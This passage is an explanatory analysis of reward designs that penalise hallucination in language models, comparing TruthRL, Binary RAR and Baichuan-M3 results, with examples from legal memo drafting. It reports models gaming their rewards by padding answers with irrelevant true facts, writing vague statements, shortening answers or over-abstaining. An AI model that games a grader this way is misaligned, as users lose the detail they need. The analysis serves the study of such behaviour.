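The weights would need to change for legal work. Leaving completeness aside, they penalize a fabrication over six times as heavily as a missed item, so a model should mention an item only if it is at least 87% confident that the item exists. That may be sensible for describing a shopper's interests, but a false "there is no such clause" could harm a lawyer as much as an invented clause.

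Counting each kind of error only once per answer could also cause problems in a long memo. If every attempt in a group contains at least one fabrication, they all lose 0.45, whether they contain one or ten. A separate penalty for each fabrication would distinguish between them.

### The same training with and without a penalty

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their comparison run gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. These are the averages over four sets of questions with retrieved passages:

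| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-valued reward | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-valued reward | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

The models gave between three and four fewer wrong answers for each right answer they lost. That is a good trade if a user would act on a wrong answer without noticing the error. But Qwen ended with slightly fewer right answers than the 38.6% it had before training, so the penalty cancelled the whole gain in right answers from the two-valued reward. Llama also lost many right answers on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where its share fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and it abstained on 69% of the questions.

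Developers can adjust this trade by changing the reward for an abstention. If that reward is a, and the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2

Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, the set they trained on:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
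|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points, but right answers by another 6.1 points.

Wei and colleagues also tried labelling the questions on which the model should abstain. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they labelled the question and rewarded the model for abstaining on it. Adding this to the two-valued reward lowered Llama's wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, a much smaller reduction than the three-valued reward achieved. Adding it to the three-valued reward made almost no difference. They think the labels go out of date because training changes which questions the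 model can answer.

The wrong answers include misreadings, so these results don't measure invention alone. TruthRL also gives full reward for a right answer that the model gives from memory, even when the passages don't contain it.

### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward called Binary RAR for answers that the model writes from memory. A judge compares the finished answer with text retrieved from the web. The reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts that text, and 0 otherwise. On short questions, "I don't know" also earns 1. The experiments compared this with two other rewards on Qwen3-8B:

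| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General judge's score alone | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes the gains as reductions of 39.3% and 54.4%, relative to the starting rates. More than a third of the claims in long answers were still wrong after training.

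In the run with a general judge, where nothing checked the facts, long answers became slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so the reward for avoiding such errors was small.

It may seem strange that a model which earns full reward for "I don't know" doesn't say it every time. The reason is a second term in the training, the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original output probabilities. In theory, the best the model can do is

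new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Every answer that earns 1 has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so these answers keep their proportions to one another. Suppose the model was originally right 20% of the time on a question, abstained 10% of the time and was wrong 70% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers, it would be right 67% of the time and abstain 33% of the time. On a question that it never gets right, it would always abstain.

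Real training doesn't go this far, but the pattern is similar. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

Training that keeps the proportions among error-free answers can still make answers shorter, because a short answer is more likely to be free of errors. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' model lost half of its supported claims, perhaps partly because they trained it without a KL penalty. It also started with 85% of its claims supported, so any claim it left out was likely to be a supported one.

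To prevent a model from inventing document contents, Binary RAR would need a stricter rule that requires support from the documents, as Wang and colleagues' rule does. For example, the three acquisition files never mention a regulatory inquiry, so the claim "The documents disclose a regulatory inquiry" may not contradict anything in them. A judge that looks only for contradictions could let it pass.

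All-or-nothing rewards also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy when the output is long. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, independently. A perfectly grounded answer with 6 claims would pass 83% of the time, but a perfectly grounded memo with 100 claims would pass only 5%. The model would learn very little from such a reward except to write shorter memos.

### How developers keep the answers useful

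A model can nearly always invent less by writing less. With β at 0.001, Binary RAR produced very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Wang and colleagues' deduction for answers with little detail has the same purpose, but the answers still lost more than half of their claims. The researchers also tried three other ways to keep long answers detailed, and each had a drawback.

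Vagueness and padding are harder to notice, because the answer can stay long. When the reward was the share of claims that were supported, Qwen3-8B learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to write general statements that are hard to get wrong. Its helpfulness score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicts had a similar effect. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a true claim can't make up for a false one, so padding doesn't raise the reward. But a model can still write "the agreement contains provisions on termination" where a lawyer needs the notice period, so something else, such as a rubric criterion, has to reward including it.

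*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, trained with both a rubric and a check on each claim. The previous model, M2, was trained mainly on rubrics. Once it met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which raised the risk of hallucination. For M3, a second system therefore splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources to check them. M2's problem could also arise in a model like GLM-5.1, which already meets over 90% of its criteria.

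M3's training increases the penalty for unsupported claims as the model gets better at the task. To see why this helps, suppose an early attempt at the acquisition memo meets two of ten criteria and contains four inventions. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per invention, it scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is worse than a blank page. One simple way to scale the penalty is to multiply it by the share of criteria met. The memo then scores 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is better than a blank page. A later memo that meets eight criteria and has the same number of inventions scores 0.48, and removing them would add 0.32.

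Checking every claim takes many searches, since one training step can produce thousands of claims. Baichuan saves the verdicts and reuses them for claims with nearly the same meaning, which cuts searches by about 85%. But the system can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage. Similarly, in the acquisition memo, the checker could accept a 12% discount because it had already approved one of 8%.

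### What a penalty adds to a reward for correct detail

Wei and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that compares a reward for right answers with and without a penalty on the same model and passages, and its answers are short. No published study seems to make this comparison for long documents with a rubric like LAB's. Wang and colleagues compare their models before and after training, as do Hui and colleagues, and the general judge in the Binary RAR experiments rewarded overall quality rather than correct detail.

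A penalty for invention probably helps most where the rubric doesn't already discourage it. When the files don't contain the answer, a penalty can make declining to answer score higher than inventing one. It can also cover statements that no criterion mentions. It helps less when the model can find the required figure, because a reward for the correct figure already discourages inventing one. That reward also teaches the model to look for the figure, whereas the model can avoid a penalty by leaving the figure out.

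Wang and colleagues found that the two skills developed at different speeds. On trivia questions, MiMo's wrong answers dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while its right answers increased only slightly. Most of the rise in right answers came later.

For GLM-5.1, a penalty would also have required a grader with access to the client's files, which LAB's grader apparently lacks. Even with such a grader, if inventions are rare, most of the claims it flags may be false alarms, as in the earlier calculation. Penalizing those correct claims would teach the model to leave out details that a lawyer needs.
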